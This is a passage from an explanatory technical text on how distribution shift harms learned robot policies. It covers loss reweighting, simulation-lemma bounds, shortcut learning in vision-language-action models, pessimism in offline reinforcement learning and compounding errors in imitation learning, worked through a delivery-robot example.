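They then replaced some of the images with noisy ones, which the classifier got right only about 40% of the time. Their planner held up well in two other kinds of task, a grid of flowers and a frozen lake, partly because its earlier belief and its knowledge of how the world changes could outweigh a bad image. It did worse at the junction, where the classifier was often highly confident in wrong predictions about noisy images. A check that discards uncertain predictions let these through, and they caused larger errors in the belief. Two existing learning methods sometimes did significantly worse than the planner that ignored the camera. A camera that improves decisions in familiar conditions can therefore make them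 worse after a shift if the robot trusts it as much as before.

### Reweighting the training loss

In the corridor example, the robot's new average cost follows from its training record and the new mix of corridors. This works for any covariate shift. Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss on an input x, and let p_train(x) and p_use(x) be how often that input occurs in training and in use. Then

average loss in use = average over training of w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

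The weight w(x) is the number of times more common an input is in use than it was in training. Glass junctions have a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, and ordinary ones a weight of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Entering at once costs 32 m on average between glass walls and 12 m between ordinary ones. The training average is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 32 = 14 m

and the weighted average is

0.9 × ⅓ × 12 + 0.1 × 7 × 32 = 26 m

An engineer who knew the share of glass in the new building could have predicted the loss before using the robot there. The example also shows why a low average loss in training is weak evidence that a robot will do well after a shift. Training puts little pressure on a network to do well on rare inputs, and a shift may make those inputs common. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns ten chores and improves its average score by getting worse at sweeping and better at loading the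 dishwasher. Its engineers see a good average, but the robot works poorly for a customer who mostly wants the floor swept.

The formula requires that every input that can occur in use also occurred in training. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states this condition and notes that a nonzero frequency alone is not enough for reliable estimates. The known guarantees also require the average of w² over the training data to be finite, which it often isn't in practice. If the training buildings had no glass at all, the weight would be 0.7 / 0, and the training record would place no limit on the loss between glass walls, where the predictor might be right every time or never. In this example, the robot would still lose at most 50 m per junction, but because of the building rather than anything it learned.

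Rare inputs make the weighted average unreliable well before their frequency reaches zero. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 junctions and 10% of them have glass. The weighted average then depends mainly on those 100 junctions, each of which counts seven times. A standard rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. By that rule, the estimate is about as reliable as one from 200 junctions in the new building. If only 1% of the training junctions had glass, that number would drop to about 20. *Stratified Learning* (2021), which proposes an alternative to weighting, also notes that large weights make predictions unreliable.

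Engineers also have to know the weights. Glass corridors are easy to count, but a robot's input is a camera image, and nobody knows how often each possible image occurs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly. Reweighting also helps only if the right answer to each input stays the same. If the doors in the new building look the same but are now locked, the loss rises even if every weight equals one.

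### What a wrong model costs over many steps

Reweighting applies to one decision at a time. A robot that plans ahead also has to predict where each action will take it, and a shift can make those predictions wrong. The *simulation lemma* gives an upper bound on how much those wrong predictions can distort the robot's estimate of a plan's value. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often a learning agent must visit a state before it can trust its model of that state.

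Kearns and Singh compare a real environment with a model whose rewards and transition probabilities are each off by at most α. Their proof shows that routes with a very rare transition contribute little to the average reward because the agent seldom takes them. On the other routes, an error of α is small compared with the probability it distorts, so it changes the probability of the whole route by only a small proportion at each step. They conclude that the model predicts the total reward of any policy to within ε if α is no larger than about (ε / NTG)², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible total reward. Under this bound, halving the prediction error requires the model's errors to be four times smaller.

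Later versions measure the model's errors differently and give exact constants. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this one for a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1) / 4

V is the policy's expected total reward in the real environment, and V̂ is what the model predicts for the same policy. The terms on the right have these meanings:

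- ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step. The robot can make this error at every step, so it counts H times.
- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, added up over all the states. If the model puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place, ε_T is 0.02, because that 1% is missing from one state and extra in another.
- H(H − 1)/4 is there because a wrong next state can affect the reward at every later step. A share ε_T/2 of the probability goes astray at each step, and it can change the total by as much as the number of steps that remain. Those remaining steps add up to H(H − 1)/2.

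The effect of an error about where the robot will end up therefore grows with the square of the task's length, while the effect of an error about reward grows only in proportion to the length. For tasks with no fixed end, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the bound is ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²), so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps.

Over long tasks, this bound becomes far too large because it adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model still places correctly. This gives a smaller bound, which they prove can't be improved. The table compares the two bounds for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step and predicts every reward correctly.

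| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the statement that the lemma's dependence on the horizon and the error is "structurally tight". The first row is consistent with this, since the two bounds are nearly equal when the total error is small. By the last row, the original bound is five times the largest reward the robot could earn.

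Lobel and Parr's worst case is an environment where the agent can't recover from an error. For example, a robot's model might predict smooth driving when the new building actually gives it a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck for good. After 100 steps, it would still be moving in only 37% of runs. The corridor robot does much better because it can continue after a wrong turn, which adds 40 m to its route. Its extra distance grows in proportion to the number of junctions, by an average of 12 m each. Its errors become unrecoverable only if the battery runs out.

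The lemma limits how badly a robot can misjudge a single plan. Lobel and Parr also bound how much it can lose by choosing the plan that looks best in a wrong model. This bound is twice as large, because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. Averaged over all the junctions in the new building, the model's estimate for entering is off by 12 m and its estimate for looking is correct, so the robot loses at most 12 m. It actually loses 10 m, which is the 12 m error minus the 2 m by which the robot thought entering was better.

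These are upper bounds on the loss, and the actual loss is often smaller. The lemma uses the largest error at any state, so a badly modelled staircase raises the bound even for a robot that never uses stairs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version with one term for the model's bias and another for how much the robot's policy differs from the one that collected the data. When the robot makes different choices from that earlier policy, it can end up in places where its model is less accurate.

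A model with very few errors can still be of little help if the robot doesn't know where they are. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that a simulator that is wrong about only one action in one state can, in the worst case, contain no useful information about the real task. The number of real trials the robot needs may then grow with the total number of states, as it would without a simulator. The paper also identifies conditions that rule out such cases, so the result limits what can be guaranteed without those conditions but doesn't describe typical simulators.

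### When a shift does no harm

An outdated belief does no harm if it leads to the same action as a correct one. If the share of glass junctions rises from 10% to 15%, the predictor's accuracy falls to 87.5%. The robot's confidence is now wrong, but entering is still the better choice. It drives 15 m instead of 14 m, and correcting its confidence would not shorten the drive. The share of glass can double to 20% before the robot should begin to look. Above that, the wrong belief adds 2 m to the drive for every additional ten points of glass.

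Some shifts don't change how far the robot drives. A robot whose predictor was right 70% of the time would already look at every junction, and it would still drive 16 m per junction if the accuracy fell to 55%. Other shifts shorten the drive. In a building without glass, the robot's accuracy would rise to 95% and it would drive 12 m per junction.

So the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms the agent's decisions. A small change near the 85% threshold can do more harm than a large one far from it. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that a shift should be judged by its effect on the whole robot's performance. In their example, a delivery drone may fail to detect both a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. A test of the vision model would count each as one missed object, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a crash. They want engineers to trace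 each error through the rest of the system, including the planner, other sensors and fallback manoeuvres.

Their argument rests on hypothetical robots, but it is consistent with the corridor arithmetic and with Schäfers and colleagues' experiments, in which similar image noise did much more damage at the traffic junction than on the frozen lake. Acting on the argument is harder. Engineers can measure a detector's accuracy on stored images, but to measure how its errors affect a delivery, they have to run the whole robot, or a good simulation of it, under the conditions that worry them. Sinha and colleagues concede that the early methods for monitoring a robot while it works were often not aimed at the task's goal, or offered no guarantees under shift.

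An engineer can compare the corridor robot's confidence estimate with a threshold. A policy that turns images directly into movements may have no explicit estimate to check, yet it can still behave as if nine in ten corridors lead to the goal, because that was true where it trained.

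## Which assumptions does training build into a policy, and how do they fail?

If the delivery robot trains long enough in the same few buildings, its network can learn to recognise each junction from the camera image and memorise which corridor is right. Looking first would then add 6 m at every training junction without improving the choice, so a method that rewards short trips will train the robot never to look. In a new building, the same network may pick the right corridor only 70% of the time. Looking would now be the better choice, but the robot still goes straight in. It does so because looking was a waste of time in every building where it trained, even though no engineer programmed in that assumption.

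*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure. With enough practice it learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would do better to peek, but it has learned to use the map instead.

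This failure doesn't require distribution shift. Even if the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, the robot will still misread some maps because it trained on a limited number of them. An image classifier also makes more errors on new images than on its training images, but its best strategy is still to give the most likely label. The robot's best strategy can change because it has another option whose value depends on how often it misreads maps, and it never misread one in training. Distribution shift makes the failure worse by lowering the robot's accuracy further.

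Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea by having an agent guess the labels of small pictures of clothing, with ten labels to choose from. A correct guess ended the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent lost a point and had to guess again, up to 20 times. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. When the trained agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess at every later step. The picture had not changed and the agent had no memory, so the same action still had the highest estimated value.

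All three agents did equally well in training, but two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. If the first guess is right 90% of the time, the agent that repeats itself loses 20 points on every picture it gets wrong, or an average of 2 points per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces that average to about 0.9 points. Working through the labels reduces it to 0.5, even if the agent's ranking of the other nine labels is no better than chance.

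### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a hidden POMDP. The agent's training experience D is compatible with many environments because it doesn't determine what happens in situations the agent never met. Each possible environment M is an ordinary, fully observed MDP, to which a Bayesian agent would assign a probability P(M | D). In the hidden POMDP, each episode starts by drawing one M from this distribution and keeps it fixed. The agent observes the state s but not M. The complete state is the pair (M, s), so the problem is partially observed even if the agent's sensors show all of s. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part is what the agent has not learned.

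The value of a policy π in this problem is

J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected total reward in environment M. (J stood for a cost earlier. Here higher is better.) Ghosh and colleagues prove that J(π) equals the reward the agent should expect in use, as long as its initial probabilities correctly describe how environments arise. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best policy for new situations.

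That policy usually needs memory, because the result of one action is evidence about M. An agent without memory may have to randomise instead. Suppose it considers a picture 80% likely to show a sneaker and 20% likely to show a boot, and can keep guessing until it is right. It should guess sneaker twice as often as boot, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which leads to 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in the proportion 80 to 20 would lead to 1.0, and an agent that remembered its first guess would make only 0.2.

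An action can also be the best choice under uncertainty without being the best in any single environment. For example, looking wastes 6 m if the robot already knows which building it is in, so it makes sense only when the robot doesn't know. An engineer who worked out the best policy for each possible building and then combined them would never get a policy that looks.

A policy can also fail despite being optimal in almost every environment. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 points per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is the best policy in 99% of the environments, but it loses an average of 1.01 points per step across all of them. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at each step loses half as much. Ghosh and colleagues use a general version of this example to prove that a policy can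 be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 100% and still do worse than random behaviour.

Nobody can list all the environments compatible with a robot's training, so LEEP, a practical method, uses a rough substitute. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. Training rewards each policy for doing well on its sample and penalises it for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. It can therefore still choose an action that only one of the four policies favours.

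In tests on four games from Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method it builds on, in three games and matched it in the fourth. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having several policies did not explain the whole gain.

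This is good evidence that the problem is real and that hedging helps, but it comes from games. Ghosh and colleagues concede that a few samples are a crude approximation and that better approximations may be hard to scale. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can hedge by varying their actions but can't rule out what has already failed.

Behavior cloning can also produce a policy that fails to gather information. A person who steers a robot through a familiar building has no reason to stop and look, so the demonstrations contain no examples of this behavior for the policy to copy.

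### Cues that stand in for the task

A policy can also do well in training by relying on something that merely accompanies the right action. If the right corridor in the training buildings usually had brighter lights, a policy that followed the lights would score about as well as one that read the signs. The training data do not determine which policy the engineers get, a problem machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*. Testing on more recordings from the same buildings doesn't help much, because the lights are a good guide there too.

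de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car that learns from camera images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign that the driver is braking, so a policy can copy the driver accurately by braking when the light is on. On the road this policy doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until it brakes. Covering the dashboard would make it a better driver.

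"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes experiments that added the previous action to a policy's inputs in several simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when it played. The paper also reprints results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, which compared policies with and without the car's recent path as an input. The policy with the path predicted held-out data better, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also collided nearly twice as often on average, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

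Under Good's theorem, free information never hurts an agent that uses it correctly, but a policy trained to imitate an expert can learn to use the previous action incorrectly. The expert's previous action predicts the next one well because the expert had reasons for both. Once the policy is in control, the previous action is its own and may have been a mistake, yet the policy still relies on it to choose the next one.

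*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) accepts that this failure occurs but disputes its cause. It describes a "latching effect", in which a car that begins to brake keeps braking, and attributes it to covariate shift. It argues that the idea of a policy mistaking an effect for a cause is hard to formalise, because actions do affect the states that follow. The disagreement matters mainly for the choice of remedy. de Haan and colleagues try to identify the inputs that drive the expert's choices, by questioning the expert or by testing policies that use different inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* instead proposes measuring how far the policy's states have drifted from the expert's and correcting for that drift. On both accounts, low error on recorded driving is weak evidence that a policy will drive well.

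### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

VLAs learn from far more data than these early policies did, but they still take shortcuts. *LIBERO* is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms on which many VLAs now have very high success rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes three failures of such high-scoring models, with the example of picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket:

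- With the soup replaced by another object, or removed altogether, the models still carried out the original grasp.
- With the instruction replaced by meaningless tokens, they made almost the same movements as before.
- With the soup moved away from its usual place, they still reached for the old position.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these qualitative observations do not prove that the models memorised the tasks. A model may instead detect that the soup has moved but be unable to reach its new position. And if a scene suggests only one sensible task, doing that task after a nonsensical instruction isn't obviously wrong. To find the cause, researchers have to look at what the training data reward and then change those data.

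*APT* (2026) shows how little a model may lose in training by ignoring its instructions. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. Then

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The middle part is how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the model has the image. The instruction's contribution can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If 99% of the recordings of a scene come with one instruction and 1% with another, that uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so training puts hardly any pressure on the model to use the instruction. *APT* argues that training also tends toward the policy that ignores the instruction, because that policy is simpler.

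The effect is large in practice. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, against 47.8% for the same model with instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instructions from VLAs that had trained with them. The models kept high success rates on LIBERO, and their grasps still centred on the object from the training task. These results reflect the design of the tests as much as the models, since a test that a robot can pass without instructions can't show that it follows them.

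Experiments that alter the training data give stronger evidence about the cause. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to film a few tasks of its own from a few angles, so the camera angle indicates which task is likely. In simulation, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but reached for a can of Coke. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different laboratories' recordings.

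They derive a formula for a simple case with two sets of recordings that share no tasks and no camera angles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the link between task and angle is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of angles within each set, measured as entropy in bits. If each set has one task and one angle, C is zero and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, which is 2 bits apiece, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The formula assumes that tasks and angles are independent within each set.

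They then checked this on a real robot arm. They trained the VLA π0 further on two tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and tested each task from the other angle. π0 succeeded 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. After they added recordings of a third task filmed from both angles, the success rate rose to 75% and the wrong-task errors disappeared. Adding angles can also hurt. In a simulated test with a smaller VLA, they increased the number of angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, and success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero because the angle had become an even better clue to the task.

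Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts a model trained on the whole collection uses. Two later papers suggest that ignoring the instruction is only one of them. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that a VLA can respond to both the wording and the image and still choose the wrong action, because it has tied each instruction to a particular movement. This can happen when the training data never pair one instruction with scenes that call for different actions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models in which the instruction selects a familiar path or location and the image only adjusts the details. Making such a model respond more strongly to language may not help it reach an object that has moved, and may strengthen its tendency to repeat the familiar movement.

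These accounts fit different results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. A model that moves the same way after its instruction is scrambled is probably relying on the scene. Either habit could make a model reach for the soup's old position, so the movement alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) deliberately added a misleading cue to a robot arm's training demonstrations. The arm had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it sideways or upward, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. The policy succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials against the white background that usually accompanied the sideways pull. It often pulled sideways and made the upper book fall.

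Agia's remedy, CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures over a small number of trial runs. It identified sideways pulls against white backgrounds as harmful, and retraining without the worst demonstrations raised the policy's successes from 11 to 21 in 25 trials (84%). The exact rates are uncertain with so few trials, but the improvement is hard to attribute to chance. Because the change was in the data, the experiment also supports the explanation that the background had misled the robot. A competing method attributed the failures to the book on top, which was present in them but had not caused them.

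A policy may also adopt the more common of two good strategies and fail when only the other still works. Agia trained a robot to tuck a bin under a shelf, using twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of lifting it into place. The trained policy always slid the bin. When Agia changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the camera could not detect, the policy failed every time. This is a concept shift, like that of the locked doors. Lifting worked both before and after the change, and the training data included many demonstrations of it. After CUPID rebalanced the demonstrations, the success rate rose to between 84% and 88%. Curating the data also improved π0 on this task, so its broad earlier training had not been enough to make it ignore the brittle strategy.

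### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Some policies estimate how good each action is and choose the one with the highest estimate, so they also rely on that estimate being about right. If ten actions are equally good, the robot's estimate of each might have an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the robot picks the highest of the ten, which is on average 1.54 too high. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 4.6 too high. The overestimate also grows with the number of actions. With a standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.56 for two actions and 2.5 for a hundred.

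The robot gets less than it estimated in this example, but its choice loses nothing because every option was equally good. It does lose when its errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose it has one familiar action, correctly estimated at 10 points, and nine unfamiliar ones that are really worth 8 points each, with a typical error of 3 points in each estimate. Each unfamiliar action looks better than the familiar one about 25% of the time. With nine of them, at least one looks better 93% of the time, and the robot then passes over its best option. Distribution shift tends to make such errors larger, and a rule that picks the highest estimate favors actions whose value is overestimated.

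The subgoal planner has the same weakness, but with underestimates rather than overestimates. It heads for the subgoal with the lowest estimated cost, and the network's estimate for that subgoal will often be too low.

The problem is most serious in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded attempts without letting the robot try anything new. Many such methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. (In the subgoal equation, Q was a cost.) They adjust each estimate toward the target

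r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the robot received, s′ is the next state and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The maximum includes actions that nobody took in the recordings, so an overestimate of one of them enters the target and then spreads to earlier states. If the target gained 1.54 points of error at each of ten steps and γ were 1, the estimate at the start would be about 15 points too high. A robot that could try the overrated action would soon find out, but a fixed set of recordings never corrects it.

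This problem arises in recent robots when a VLA proposes several action chunks and a second network, the *critic*, picks the one with the highest estimated value. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) points out that some methods train the critic without evaluating any unseen actions. But when the robot is working, the critic still has to rank chunks unlike any in its training data.

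### Pessimism and its price

The usual reply is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimate of any action about which the data contain little information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where optimism about unfamiliar actions is useful because it leads the agent to try them and learn. Offline, the agent learns nothing from its optimism until it fails in use. The pessimistic estimate is

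Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ is a penalty that grows as the relevant data get scarcer. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q̃.

In the example with nine unfamiliar actions, a penalty of twice the standard deviation of the error would be 6 points. The robot would then choose an unfamiliar action worth 8 points only if it estimated the action's value at more than 16. The chance that it chooses any of the nine falls from 93% to about 3%. But if there were just one unfamiliar action, and it were really worth 12 points, more than the familiar one, the robot would choose it 75% of the time without the penalty and only 9% of the time with it.

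Pessimism also has a theoretical advantage. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the guarantee for a pessimistic method depends on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, rather than every state and action.

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) show that a four-legged robot's policy can fail when the penalty for uncertainty is too small or too large. They trained five versions of part of a network that predicts the robot's movements, and measured uncertainty by how much the five disagreed. The policy then practised on these predictions, with a penalty for going where the five disagreed. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in practice by exploiting errors in the predictions, but in the tests it collided with things or could not walk at all. With a weight of 2 or more, the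 robot mostly stood still. A weight of 1 produced a policy that walked well.

Li and colleagues concede that the weight may need adjusting for each task. An engineer who chose it by the imagined rewards would choose the wrong one, because those rewards were highest for the policies that failed.

Researchers who train VLAs disagree about how much pessimism to use. *ALOE* (2026) combines several critics pessimistically and reports gains on four real manipulation tasks. *ROVE* (2026) estimates only how promising each state is, without scoring individual actions. In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) argue that penalising every unfamiliar action ties the policy to the recorded behaviour, which is a handicap if that behaviour was poor. Their critic instead learns to rank actions by quality. When they improved a VLA with a small amount of data in simulation, its average success rate was 38.2 percentage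 points higher than with the next best method. The robot could keep practising after the offline stage, however, so the result does not show that pessimism is unnecessary for a robot that gets no further practice.

### Are value errors the main problem?

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that the way offline reinforcement learning methods turned values into actions often mattered more than the way they learned the values. Until then, researchers had mostly blamed poor performance on bad value estimates. The study separately varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy, over more than 15,000 training runs. One common method copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values. Another moves the policy toward higher-valued actions while keeping it near the recorded ones. With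 the same value functions, the second method did as well as the first or better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Trained policies also continued to learn by practising in six simulated tasks, where their error was the distance between their actions and an expert's. In many tasks, the error on recorded states did not change at all. The error on states that the policies themselves reached did fall, and it also predicted performance best. The policies already acted about as well as they could in familiar states. For the same reason, data that covered many states tended to be more useful than data from a better demonstrator that covered fewer.

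Park and colleagues present this as a challenge to the focus on pessimism, which mainly guards against unfamiliar actions in familiar states. But the value-learning methods in their main comparison were chosen or designed to avoid querying unseen actions, so the results show what goes wrong after a method has dealt with the worst overestimation, not that overestimation is harmless.

Value errors became important again when tasks got longer. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They removed camera images and unfamiliar goals to rule out poor coverage as a cause of failure. No method solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem either.

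One proposed cause of failure on long tasks is that each value estimate learns from the next one, which passes errors back along the whole task. An experiment isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose correctly between two actions in hundreds or thousands of successive states and returns to the start after any mistake. A method that passed values back 64 steps at a time did better on long locks than one that passed them back one step at a time, because it had 64 times fewer chances to pass on an error. Shortening the chain also helped on robot tasks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this can't always be safe, because cutting a long task into short pieces may discard information about distant consequences that no algorithm can recover.

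## How do small errors grow until the task fails?

Suppose a delivery robot tracks its position by counting wheel turns, with a typical error of 5 cm on every metre. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too long as too short, many of them cancel, and the typical total error grows with the square root of the distance. After 100 m, the total is typically 5 × √100 = 50 cm. If every metre comes out 5 cm short, the errors all add up, and the robot is off by 5 m. Over 400 m, the random errors would total about 1 m and the systematic ones 20 m.

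A change of floor can turn random errors into systematic ones. Engineers measure how far each wheel turn carries the robot on a hard floor, and the remaining errors are mostly random. On thick carpet, the wheels may slip slightly in the same direction on every turn. A robot that still treats its errors as random then calculates that its position estimate is accurate to within about half a metre, when it is really off by 5 m. That is half the length of a 10 m corridor, so the robot may look up the wrong junction on its map.

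Heading errors do more harm because each one changes the direction of all later travel. If the robot turns 0.1° too far in every metre without detecting it, after 100 m it is 10° off course and nearly 9 m to one side. The sideways error grows with the square of the distance.

The usual remedy is feedback. If the robot recognises a door number every 20 m and corrects its position there, the 5 cm bias never adds up to more than 1 m. Gammelli and colleagues treat such corrections as essential to the loop of seeing, thinking and acting, because they work even when the robot's model of its own motion is wrong. But the robot has to make the right correction for the place where it has ended up, and a policy that only copies an expert may not have learned that correction.

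### How a copied policy creates its own shift

A cloned policy's mistakes take it into situations missing from the expert's recordings, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can worsen the policy's performance. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restated the result and proposed a remedy.

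Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε. To make its first error at step t, the policy must get the previous t − 1 steps right, so the chance of this is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, the policy is lost from then on and pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this informal version of the argument. Adding up the possibilities gives

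expected extra cost = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1) ≤ T²ε

When ε is small, each step has a chance of about ε of being where the first error occurs, and on average about half the task remains after it. The sum is therefore close to T²ε/2. As in the simulation lemma, the square appears because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones.

The cost is much lower if mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine a run that the policy starts and the expert finishes. Handing over one step later adds at most u, and only if the policy errs at that step. It takes T such changes to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the policy alone, so the extra cost is at most

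uTε

Here ε must be the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, which may be higher than the rate on the expert's recordings. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and uTε grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and uTε can again grow with T². For the corridor robot, u is the 40 m that a wrong turn adds. At 90% accuracy over ten junctions, the formula gives 40 × 10 × 0.1 = 40 m, which equals the robot's average extra distance.

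The table shows the two extremes for a few cases. In the last column, each error costs one step.

| Steps | Error rate per step | Chance of at least one error | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 107 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 368 | 1 |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 402 | 5 |

A policy that is right 99.9% of the time has a 39% chance of making at least one error over 500 steps. If it never recovers from the first error, it loses 107 steps on average, over 200 times as many as if it always recovers. Without recovery, making the task five times as long, from 100 steps to 500, makes the loss 22 times as large. At an error rate of 1%, the policy loses about 400 of the 500 steps, and the loss can't grow much further because few steps are left.

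Ross and colleagues found that behavioral cloning failed in two video games. In a kart race on a track without barriers, the cloned policy did not improve with more of the expert's laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

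### When errors grow exponentially

In the T²ε bound, each action is either right or wrong, which suits a choice between two corridors. But a robot also has to steer, and steering at 3.1° when the expert would have chosen 3.0° is only slightly wrong. The effect of such a small error depends on whether the deviation shrinks or grows over the following steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's error can grow exponentially even in a system that looks easy to control. The system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially, both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the state leads to a small change in its action. The learner sees n demonstrations but doesn't know how the system responds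 to actions.

They prove that there are tasks of this kind, with H steps, in which the error in use is at least of the order of

min(1.05ᴴ × εₙ, c)

where εₙ is roughly the smallest error that a learner can guarantee in the expert's own states, and c is a limit that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers every policy that is smooth, acts only on the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The training method makes no difference, so offline reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations doesn't help.

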